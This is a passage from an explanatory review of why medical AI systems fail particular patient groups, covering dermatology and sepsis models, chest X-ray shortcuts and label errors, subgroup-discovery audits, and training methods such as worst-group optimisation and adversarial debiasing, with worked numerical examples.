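Later work suggests skin tone accounts for only a small part of that drop. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) reports a small effect of skin tone when tested on the same images, and notes that pooled analyses put the gap at a few points of AUROC. It examines whether a difference in the mix of diseases matters more, and cites earlier evidence of this from a commercial system for remote skin diagnosis.

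Suppose a model is right about 90% of common skin diseases and 60% of rare ones, whatever the patient's skin tone. If rare diseases make up 20% of the images of light skin and 50% of those of dark skin, its accuracy will be 84% on light skin and 75% on dark skin. Adding images of common diseases on dark skin would not close that gap. In Sutariya and Petersen's study of skin lesions, too, differing prevalence apparently explained the gap in accuracy.

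Differences in prevalence alone cannot explain every result. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) tested the chatbot on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, grouped by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (the lightest skin) to type VI (the darkest). For melanoma, sensitivity and specificity were both significantly lower for types III to VI than for types I and II. A different threshold for calling a lesion melanoma would have raised one and lowered the other, so the chatbot was worse at telling melanoma from other lesions in the darker group, though the lesions in that group may have been harder to diagnose.

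*Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) also reports a difference of 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the diagnostic accuracy of SkinGPT-4, a model built for skin disease, on the lightest and darkest skin. This figure depends on the judgement of the one dermatologist who rated the model's answers.

There is much less evidence about children and pregnant patients, partly because studies leave them out. Seah and colleagues included only patients over 16, and both 2026 studies of the Epic Sepsis Model discussed here included only adults. One of these, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), tested the model's second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system.

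Pregnancy normally raises the heart rate and the white-cell count, which in other adults can be signs of infection. A sepsis model could therefore raise false alarms in pregnant patients or learn to ignore real warning signs. Dutta and colleagues had data on 1,397 obstetric admissions, but only one met the definition of sepsis used in most research, and only one met the definition used for public health surveillance. With a single case, the AUROC is just the share of the other patients who had lower scores, so the values of 0.80 under the research definition and 0.04 under the surveillance definition are not evidence of how well the model works in pregnancy.

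### Differences between hospitals

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than the developer's figure. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, but only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other independent tests found AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

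The disagreement with Epic was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of the updated model gives another possible cause, that the first version used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Like the chest drain, the order predicts the diagnosis well in old records but does not help find patients whom nobody has yet recognised as ill.

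Epic released the second version in 2022. At the four health systems in the 2026 study, the old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one 0.82 to 0.92. The new version was better at every site and at every threshold. But in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

The second version still does much better for some patients than for others. Dutta and colleagues tested it in a silent trial, in which the model scored live patients but staff could not see the scores. Across 198,494 hospital visits, the AUROC was 0.89. In 68% of those visits the patient went home from the emergency department, and most such patients are fairly easy to score lower than someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who had most of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75.

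Accuracy also varied by department. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. One reason may be that the usual signs of sepsis are less informative in very ill patients, many of whom have abnormal results anyway. In one hospital, 95% of the recorded variables were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department but only 38% were in intensive care, according to *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, was the only variable linked to sepsis in all nine departments studied. The same software can therefore perform worse in a hospital with many long-stay patients than in one where most patients with sepsis already have it when they arrive.

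The new model may also still depend partly on doctors' suspicions. When Dutta and colleagues counted only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, the AUROC fell to 0.75. But it did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, and the lactate cutoff may have changed the mix of patients. In the four-site study, counting only scores from before any of these orders lowered the AUROC by just 0.01 to 0.03.

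Image-reading models can also learn patterns specific to one hospital. If a hospital puts a particular mark on its X-rays and many of its patients have a certain disease, a model may associate the mark with the disease and then miss the disease at a hospital that does not use the mark. Developers often assume that the most accurate model on familiar data will also do best elsewhere. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 1,800 models that decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. The researchers trained the models on four public collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth.

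On average the assumption held, with a correlation of 0.86 between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new images. The researchers then used an optimisation procedure to look for new images on which the pattern reversed. They found 55,000, about three-quarters of the total, on which models that had been more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.60.

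A search like this could produce a reversal by overfitting, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation in another. The correlation still reversed when the two groups had entirely different designs, though the strength of the reversal changed. The correlation stayed strongly positive on randomly chosen images and was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the search had not simply picked the hardest images. The selected images showed abnormalities of the lining of the lung more often than the full set, and also differed from it in patients' sex and race and in how often medical devices were visible.

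Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the model with the best average performance could be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. The correlation supports a weaker conclusion, because it describes a tendency among 1,800 models and does not show that the top model came last. The losses may also have been small. For the overall trend to be positive, accuracy on the remaining quarter of the images must have risen at least roughly three times as fast as it fell on the selected ones. Still, a hospital cannot safely choose a product by its ranking elsewhere, even if the ranking holds for its own patients on average.

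### Labels that repeat past errors

Most large chest X-ray datasets take their labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists missed a disease more often in one group, the dataset wrongly labels more patients in that group as healthy, and a model trained on it learns to miss the disease in similar patients. Testing the model against the same kind of labels cannot reveal the error. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and radiologists recorded it in 95 people in the first group and 75 in the second. A model that copied the radiologists exactly would appear to have 100% sensitivity in both groups, but its true sensitivity would be 95% in the first and 75% in the second.

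The best-known study of missed disease in this field is by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*. They trained models on large public chest X-ray collections and counted how often each model reported "no finding" for a patient whose label listed a disease. The models made this error more often for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, younger patients and those insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. The rate was higher still for some combinations of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

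Newer models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports show a similar pattern. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested such models on five datasets from several countries. The models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, and Black women were among the groups with the highest rates of missed disease. Learning from reports removes the need for separate labels, but any omissions in the reports remain in the training data.

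In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) dispute what the 2021 results prove. The test labels came from the same source as the training labels and could contain the same errors, so a gap measured against them might come from the model, the labels or both. If 100 patients in a group are labelled as having a disease but 10 of them are healthy, a perfect model would classify those 10 as healthy and appear to miss 10% of cases.

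Differences in prevalence can also create a gap. If a disease is less common in one group, a model may give everyone in that group lower scores, and a threshold shared by all groups will then miss more of its ill members. The racial gap in missed disease that Sutariya and Petersen found on chest X-rays fits this explanation. If so, the missed diagnoses are still harmful, but changing the threshold might help more than retraining the model. Shared label errors can also hide a real gap as easily as they can create a false one.

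Only a check against better labels can settle the question. For the limb X-rays in the hidden stratification study, a radiologist re-examined images that the dataset had labelled "normal" or "abnormal". In the original labels, 92% of fractures were marked abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease, the subgroup with the lowest AUROC. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave minor findings out of their reports. They doubt that this error would harm patients, since the condition is rarely urgent or unexpected.

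Sepsis labels can fail for a more serious reason, which is that they can depend on whether staff recognised the illness. In 2026, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated was labelled as not having it. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, comparing the model's accuracy across groups will not reveal it. The study's reassuring results for race and sex therefore apply only to sepsis that staff treated. The definition also changes the overall figures. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same hospital visits and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94.

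### What more data can cure

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) distinguish a shortage of labelled data from a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the setting where it is used. Developers often treat the two as one problem. Collecting more cases can fix a shortage. If a model misses cervical hip fractures because it has seen few of them, several hundred more examples will probably help. More images will probably also help with rare skin diseases on dark skin, provided they show those diseases and not just more dark skin.

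More data from the same source does not remove a shortcut, because the new cases contain it too. Li and colleagues tested one model that had been trained on 15 million image-text pairs. Without adjustment, it did no better than guessing when the lung collapse was small and the patient had no tube. Developers need cases in which the shortcut and the disease appear separately, such as healthy lungs with a tube and collapsed lungs without one, or separate labels for the tube.

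Adding more records does not correct wrong labels either. In the example of the two groups, a model trained on ten million such records would still miss a quarter of the disease in the second group. Correcting the labels requires a source of truth that does not share the original error. For the Annalise test, three chest radiologists labelled each X-ray. They could see the patient's later images and any CT reports, so they could sometimes identify a collapse that the first reader had missed.

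Sometimes the input does not contain the information needed for a diagnosis. Seah and colleagues point out that a collapsed lung may be invisible on an X-ray of a patient who is lying down. In such a case, correct labels and millions of similar images would not help a model find it, and the patient would need a different examination, such as a CT scan.

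## Finding the groups a system fails before it is released

Developers can correct these faults only if they know which patients the system fails. The easiest way to find out is to split the test results by attributes the hospital has already recorded, such as age, sex or make of scanner. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) also recommends that doctors list the subtypes of disease that worry them most and label those in the test data. It further recommends that a specialist look for patterns in the system's errors.

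### What specialists find in the errors

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) did all of this for the hip-fracture model from the hidden stratification study. They tested it on 400 X-rays, half of which showed a fracture. The model outperformed five radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.994 against their 0.969, and made ten errors.

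The researchers found nothing unusual when they split the results by sex and age, with an AUROC of at least 0.988 in every group. They could not check race because they had no data on it. A radiologist had also defined the clinically important kinds of fracture in advance and labelled each one. The radiologists had a higher AUROC than the model only on subtle fractures, and there were just nine of those, so the researchers saw no obvious problem. The hidden stratification study, which had 38 subtle fractures, had found that the model was significantly less sensitive to them. Labelling the right subtype is therefore not enough if the test contains too few examples.

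A radiologist then read all ten errors and noticed abnormal bones in several of the X-rays. The researchers could not tell from the errors alone whether this mattered, because the model might have read many other abnormal bones correctly, so they went back through the 400 X-rays. They found six with a severely deformed hip joint or the distorted bone of Paget's disease. The model was wrong on three of these six (50%), compared with 2.5% of all the X-rays. The Wilson interval runs from 19% to 81%, and the 50% is probably too high, because the radiologist picked out the group after seeing the errors in it. Liu and colleagues recommend confirming any such finding in a larger sample. Still, nobody had thought to put Paget's disease on the list of subtypes. In the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), Oakden-Rayner says that the risks "were only detected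 via audit".

One error, which fitted no group, was a missed fracture so displaced that a doctor would find it obvious. Heat maps of the areas that most influenced the model suggested that it relied on the inner curve of the thigh bone's neck and mostly ignored the outer edge. In this X-ray, the broken pieces happened to line up into a plausible inner curve. The researchers warn that little can be concluded from a single case.

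Reading through a system's errors works best when the specialist can recognise what the failed cases share. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the reviewers could see that a model for children had mistaken normal growth plates for fractures. They would have had more trouble recognising a faint pattern of noise from one scanner. Rare groups are also easy to overlook. If one patient in 400 has a certain condition, a test of 400 people will probably contain at most a few errors from that group, and a reviewer would tend to see a single error as an accident.

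Error reviews can also contradict expectations about how a system will fail. Radiologists who find one abnormality sometimes stop looking and miss a second. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, found the same weakness in chatbots that read images, although Liu and colleagues had written in 2022 that AI does not have it. Specialists reviewed 224 answers from seven chatbots on 32 real cases, most of them orthopaedic, and catalogued 18 recurring faults, including this one. On one hip X-ray, all seven chatbots missed the same second fracture. Only 21% of the answers passed, but the researchers had chosen cases they expected the chatbots to get wrong, so this figure does not measure how the chatbots would perform on ordinary patients.

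### How an algorithm can form the groups

Subgroup discovery algorithms sort test cases into groups of similar images without using subgroup labels. The developers then measure the system's accuracy in each group. In the hidden stratification study, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version called k-means, which assigns each case to the nearest of a few centres and keeps moving the centres until the groups stop changing. Among patients with a collapsed lung, it produced a high-error group, in which 17% had a chest drain, and a low-error group, in which 84% did. It failed on the limb X-rays, where degenerative joint disease, the subtype with the lowest AUROC, was almost as common in the low-error group (8%) as in the high-error group (12%).

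Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a method that uses the model's predictions as well as the images. A separate network, trained on images paired with text, turns each image into a vector, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar images. A compression step shortens the list. Domino then adds the true diagnosis and the model's prediction for each case, and assumes that every case belongs to one of a fixed number of unknown groups. Each group has its own typical vectors, its own mix of diagnoses and its own mix of predictions. The algorithm looks for the groups that make the data most probable, by maximising:

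Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group j) × P(zᵢ | group j) × P(yᵢ | group j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | group j)^γ

Here zᵢ is the vector of case i, yᵢ its true diagnosis and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. The formula has no separate term for errors, but if most patients in a group have the disease and the model classifies most of them as disease-free, the group consists largely of missed cases.

The number γ sets how much the diagnosis and prediction count compared with the image. Suppose 90% of the patients in each of two groups have the disease, and the model clears 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. If the model clears a patient who has the disease, its prediction has no influence when γ is 0. The prediction favours the first group by 8 to 1 when γ is 1 and by about a billion to one when γ is 10, though a long image vector can produce equally large ratios in the other direction. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in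 Hidden Stratifications* reports that raising γ increased the differences in accuracy between groups, but that beyond a certain point the images within a group had less in common.

Domino describes a group by comparing the group's average vector with the vectors of thousands of phrases and returning the closest phrase. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the method in 1,235 settings with known weaknesses, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found only 36% of the weaknesses, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods found. *LADDER* (2024) describes a later method that makes more use of language, and reports a 50% improvement over earlier methods on medical images.

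The choice of vector affects which failures an algorithm can find. A model that relies on a shortcut such as a chest drain has to represent the drain in its internal features. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that those features worked about as well as Domino's for this kind of weakness on X-rays, but worked worst for rare subtypes and mislabelled cases. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that learned features often suppress the image irregularities that cause a failure, so clustering on those features cannot reveal it.

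### Finding the cause of a known gap

Comparing patients by recorded attributes such as sex can reveal a performance gap without explaining it. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models performed differently for men and women, even when the training data contained equal numbers of both. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used subgroup discovery to look for the reason in models that detect a collapsed lung. They ranked the groups by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of disease and the actual outcome (1 for disease, 0 for no disease). The best and worst groups differed in how many patients had chest drains.

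In one dataset, 23% of men without a collapsed lung had a chest drain, compared with 15% of women, so a model that relied on drains to detect collapsed lungs would give false positives more often in men. The model's AUROC differed significantly between the sexes on an ordinary test set. When the researchers made drains equally common in men and women, the difference was no longer significant.

Olesen and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had reported before. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, the best and worst groups seemed to differ in how often heart monitor cables were visible. To check, the researchers labelled 400 images. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of images in the worst group and 10% in the best. Among patients with it, they appeared in 50% of images in the worst group and 99% in the best. The model was apparently treating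 the cables as a sign of disease. The evidence is weaker than for drains, because the researchers are not radiologists and did not repeat the balancing test for cables. However, finding the shortcut took far less labelling than searching the whole dataset would have.

### Checking a discovered group on new patients

An algorithm that searches for groups a model fails can produce a misleading result. Suppose a model detects a disease in 90 of 100 elderly women who have it, and the algorithm puts the ten missed cases in one group. The group suggests that the model fails elderly women, although it detects the disease in most of them. Developers therefore have to test the model on new patients who fit the group's description.

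Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people make this mistake. They showed 15 computer-science students groups of everyday photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, and asked them to describe each group in words. The researchers then tested the model on other photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than usual. Of the descriptions, 73% were correct for groups from Domino, 49% for groups from another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and 35% for groups of randomly chosen errors. The difference between PlaneSpot and the random groups was not significant.

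Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures shown were no more likely to be correct than the rest. Three students described each group, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the groups. Doctors looking at X-rays may do better or worse, but they also cannot assume that a description is correct because it fits most of the images.

### The University of Bern study

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested on real medical images whether subgroup discovery reveals more than recorded attributes do. They used 223,228 chest X-rays from a public collection with unusually detailed records. They used 80% of the images to train a model to detect an enlarged heart, another 10% to form groups with a version of Domino, and the remaining 22,281 to measure accuracy. Overall, the model had a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity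 of 94%.

They told the algorithm to form 15 groups. They also removed the true diagnosis from Domino's formula, so that it could sort patients whose diagnosis was still unknown. The groups differed much more than those based on recorded attributes:

| | 17 recorded groups | 15 discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 711 to 18,894 | 223 to 4,354 |
| Prevalence of an enlarged heart | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |
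| Accuracy | 80% to 95% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

(The study's text gives upper limits of 94% and 0.88 for accuracy and AUROC in the recorded groups, slightly below the highest values in its own table.)

Differences in the prevalence of enlarged hearts can explain most of the range in accuracy between groups. If the model had the same sensitivity (47%) and specificity (94%) in every group, its accuracy would be 90% in a group where 8% of patients had an enlarged heart and 65% in a group where 61% did. That is close to the observed range of 61% to 92%.

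The researchers point out that sensitivity does not depend on prevalence in this way. But their algorithm used the model's own score to form the groups, which creates differences in sensitivity. If one group held every patient with a score above the threshold and another held every patient below it, sensitivity would be 100% in the first and 0% in the second, however good the model. Group A5 resembles the first. The model flagged almost everyone in it, so sensitivity was 98% and specificity 2%. In A14 the model flagged few people, and sensitivity was 15% and specificity 98%.

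The AUROC, which ignores the threshold, is a better guide. Only A5 had an AUROC significantly different from that of the other patients, at 0.67. Even this difference may come partly from the sorting, since ranking patients is harder when they all have similar scores. Bissoto and colleagues think the model's confidence is inflated in A5, and say the pattern remained after they accounted for every recorded attribute. Comparing the average score in A5 with the proportion of patients who had an enlarged heart (61%) would test for inflated confidence more directly.

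The same caution applies to a result in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, the team's earlier paper. The algorithm found a group of 738 skin lesions on which the model was only 5% accurate. Just 17 of those lesions were malignant, so the model must have raised false alarms for at least 680 of the 721 benign ones. This is useful to know, but it does not show that the lesions share anything except a high score from the model.

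Bissoto and colleagues described each group of X-rays by comparing how common each recorded attribute was inside and outside the group. They kept only differences that were statistically significant and reasonably large, roughly the difference between 50% and 35%. The direction of the X-ray mattered most, ahead of sex, ethnicity and other diseases. Front and side views mostly ended up in separate groups. So did images taken with the beam passing from back to front and those taken from front to back, which makes the heart look bigger.

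Even so, the researchers marked seven of the 15 groups as wholly or partly unknown. A4 and A14 had similar descriptions but differed by 24 points in sensitivity. The records may have lacked the attribute that mattered, such as the patient's position or form of the disease. Some groups may also have no clinical meaning, because the algorithm had to produce 15 groups even if the patients didn't fall naturally into 15 kinds. When the team replaced the network that supplied the vectors with one trained on biomedical images, the range of accuracy was similar, but the groups were different and more of them were linked to lung disease.

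Descriptions can also be too broad to act on. In the run with the biomedical network, the model's sensitivity was 17% in one group of mostly older patients. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors could check patients with these characteristics themselves. But among all patients over 60, sensitivity was 45%, almost the same as the overall 47%. Age alone therefore doesn't identify the patients the model misses, and a rule based on it would make doctors check many others unnecessarily.

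The team also tested whether discovered groups could help improve the model. Pacemakers appeared repeatedly in A10, one of the groups with the lowest accuracy. The researchers retrained the model with a method that concentrates on the group with the highest error, using only A10 membership to define the groups. On X-rays with pacemakers, the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. If this gain is real, finding groups by algorithm could replace some of the work of labelling pacemakers by hand. But only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so chance could move either figure by about six points, and the study gives no margin of error for the gain. The test covered only one group and does not show whether accuracy fell for other patients.

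### Stress tests with altered images

Comparing a group such as A10 with other patients cannot establish that pacemakers cause the errors, because the group may differ in other ways too. A stress test avoids this problem by changing only one thing in an image, so any change in the model's answer must come from that alteration. Liu and colleagues cite tests showing that a program that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays could be misled by the letters marking the left or right side of the body and by the position of the shoulders.

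Such a result shows that a model depends on a feature, but not how many patients this affects. Suppose moving the shoulders changes the answer on 10% of X-rays. If one patient in 1,000 has their shoulders in that position, about one in 10,000 will get a different answer because of it, and if half of all patients do, one in 20 will. Some of the changed answers may be correct. Developers therefore need to know how common the feature is among real patients and to check real cases that have it.

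Altered images can also test a discovery algorithm. Bissoto and colleagues added a hospital tag or bright vertical lines to their X-rays, placing each mark on 80% of images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others. The model learned to use both marks. The discovery algorithm had no information about either mark, but it separated the images into those with no mark, one mark or both, which revealed large gaps in accuracy. An analysis based on the lines alone missed the larger gaps that the tag caused. However, the researchers deliberately made the marks influential, and many real differences between patients are harder to see.

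Testers can change how they ask a chatbot a question while keeping the patient's details the same. Sharma and colleagues presented six of their cases both as multiple-choice questions and as open questions. In 16 of 42 comparisons, a chatbot passed in one format and failed in the other. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since chatbots can give different answers to the same question.

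Liu and colleagues note that generative AI can now produce whole synthetic images. These could provide examples of patients who are rare in the test data, but a generator trained on few such patients may depict them incorrectly. A diagnostic model's mistake on an unrealistic image is weak evidence of how it would perform on real patients.

### Groups that remain hidden

An audit cannot find failures in patients who are absent from the test data. The hip-fracture researchers excluded 18,981 of 69,344 hip images because they showed metal implants, and the hospital treated only patients over 16, so their audit provides no evidence about children or people with implants. A group can also be present but too small to form a cluster. The smallest group in the Bern study contained 223 images, about 1% of the test set. A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 would contribute about 22 images,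 which the clustering algorithm would probably spread among larger groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, and recommend still running standard tests on representative, accurately labelled data.

An algorithm may find a group of patients that the system diagnoses poorly but that nobody can describe. A hospital could still send everyone in that group to a specialist, as Bissoto and colleagues propose, because the algorithm can assign each new patient to a group. But developers cannot collect more data from patients they cannot describe, and doctors cannot recognise those patients without the algorithm. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes tying discovered groups to attributes that people can interpret. That would make the groups easier to act on, but the method could then miss failures unrelated to the chosen attributes.

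## Training a system to do better for the groups it serves worst

Once developers know which group a system fails, they can change how they train it. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the true diagnoses. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, so a group that makes up 1% of the cases carries 1% of the weight. Worst-group training, also known as group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

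average-loss objective: minimise Σ (share of group g × loss in group g)

worst-group objective: minimise the largest loss in any group g

Suppose groups A, B and C make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the cases, and their losses are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2. The average loss is 0.228. A change to the model that halved C's loss but raised A's to 0.21 would increase the average to 0.231, so ordinary training would reject it. Worst-group training would accept it, because the largest loss would fall from 1.2 to 0.6.

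Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical way to train large neural networks like this. Their algorithm gives each group a weight and repeats two steps. It first multiplies each weight by e^(step size × loss) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If the three groups start with equal weights and the step size is 0.5, the multipliers are 1.11, 1.22 and 1.82, and the new weights are 27%, 29% and 44%. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the weighted loss. Group C has only 1% of the cases but now has 44% of the weight in that adjustment, and its weight keeps growing for as long as its loss is the highest. (Real step sizes are usually much smaller.)

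This method can fail when a large network memorises its training cases, because the loss then falls close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with a model that recognises blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. Ordinary and worst-group training both reached 41% accuracy on new photographs from the worst group. The researchers added a strong penalty on large parameters, which stopped the network from memorising. With the penalty, worst-group training reached 87% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 38% for ordinary training. Average accuracy was about two percentage points lower with worst-group training.

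### Reweighting and oversampling

A simpler remedy is to give cases from small groups a fixed extra weight, or to show them to the model more often, which is called oversampling. After tuning, oversampling reached 83% accuracy in the worst group on the celebrity photographs, compared with 89% for worst-group training, but on a language task it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

Worst-group training has shown no advantage over oversampling on chest X-rays. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods on two large US collections, with groups defined by race, sex and age. No method did better for the worst group than oversampling the smaller groups to make all groups the same size. Training a separate model for each group did worse than oversampling in some comparisons, perhaps because each model had fewer cases to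 learn from.

The choice of groups may explain the different results. Sagawa and colleagues defined their groups around a known shortcut. Most blond people in the photographs were women, so the shortcut failed for blond men. The medical equivalent would be patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain. A group such as "women over 80" mixes patients for whom a shortcut works with patients for whom it fails, so giving the whole group more weight does less to discourage the shortcut.

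Zhang and colleagues also tried two methods that need no group labels and give extra weight to cases on which the model performs poorly. The resulting models were less accurate and more poorly calibrated. A model can perform poorly on a case because the case's label is wrong, and extra weight then trains the model to repeat the error.

### Removing group information

Models trained to detect disease in images also tend to pick up the patient's age, sex and race, which they can use as shortcuts. In adversarial training, developers train a second network to predict the patient's group from the first model's internal features. They train the first model to detect the disease while making the second network's predictions fail.

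*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving a model's features exactly the same distribution in every group would be harmful if the disease is more common in one group, because the model must then flag the same share of each. Suppose 20% of one group and 5% of another have the disease, and the model flags 12.5% of both. For every 100 people in each group, it misses at least 7.5 of the 20 who are ill in the first and raises at least 7.5 false alarms in the second. Flagging a different share cannot lower the combined minimum, because the two groups' error rates always add up to at least the difference in prevalence, here 15 percentage points.

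Developers can match the model's features across patient groups separately for people with the disease and people without it. The groups then have equal miss rates and equal false-alarm rates, even if prevalence later changes, provided the disease still looks the same. But this generally worsens calibration within groups. And if patients in one group tend to have more advanced disease, the model has to treat different degrees of severity as if they were alike.

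Parikh and colleagues tested both approaches. In four of five datasets of tabular records, removing as much group information as possible widened the gap in error rates, in one case from 5 to 31 points. On chest X-rays, it narrowed the gap from 10 to 5 points for fluid in the lungs and from 9 to 5 for an enlarged heart, even though the researchers had left out half of the women with the disease to create a difference in prevalence. Matching the features separately narrowed these gaps further, to 2 points and 1. Some group information remained in the X-ray tests, which may be why no new gap in error rates appeared. However, the difference between the sexes in positive predictive value roughly doubled.

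### Whether fairness transfers between hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Nature Medicine, 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a gap between patient groups that is closed at one hospital stays closed at others. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, one for every combination of four findings, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, or sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. They then tested these models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They also trained models on skin and eye images. For each model, they measured the gap in missed disease between two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

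Ordinary training left gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. The gap was 20 points for detecting an enlarged heart, and both worst-group and adversarial training could close it on other images from Boston while keeping a similar AUROC. The skin and eye models also had gaps, which the researchers could reduce with little loss of performance. But among models for identifying X-rays with no disease, those with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger differences in calibration between groups.

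The improvements did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Models with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high AUROC elsewhere, but the gaps between patient groups were less consistent. In five of 16 combinations of finding and patient grouping, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lung in different age groups, and −0.50 for a collapsed lung in groups defined by sex and race.

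A distribution shift can create a gap between men and women even when the model itself does not change. In California, one model trained on the Californian images wrongly classified almost equal shares of ill men and ill women as healthy. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues used 42 tests on outside data to compare ways of choosing a model when a developer cannot test it at other hospitals. On average, the models whose features contained the least information about the patient's group had smaller gaps elsewhere than the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. Adversarial training also did best of the six methods. Parikh and colleagues think earlier studies found such benefits because the methods removed only part of the group information. If so, both studies support reducing a model's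 dependence on group information without trying to eliminate it. The evidence for race is limited because only the Boston and Californian collections recorded it.

More recent studies have not settled the question of transfer. *Stride-Net* (2026) reports smaller racial gaps in those two collections without losing accuracy, but leaves validation in more varied groups of patients to future work. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares six strategies, including editing signs of age and sex out of the images. It finds no significant difference between them in how much AUROC varies across groups.

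### Levelling down

Developers can also give each group its own threshold without changing the model. This may suit gaps caused by a shared threshold, like the racial gap that Sutariya and Petersen found. But separate thresholds can close a gap without helping anyone.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer. Suppose its sensitivity is 90% for white patients and 75% for Black patients. Lowering the threshold for Black patients can raise their sensitivity to 82% before there are too many false alarms. The developers could still close the gap by levelling down, which here means raising the threshold for white patients until their sensitivity also falls to 82%. The system would then miss 80 more cancers for every 1,000 white patients with cancer, without finding any more in Black patients.

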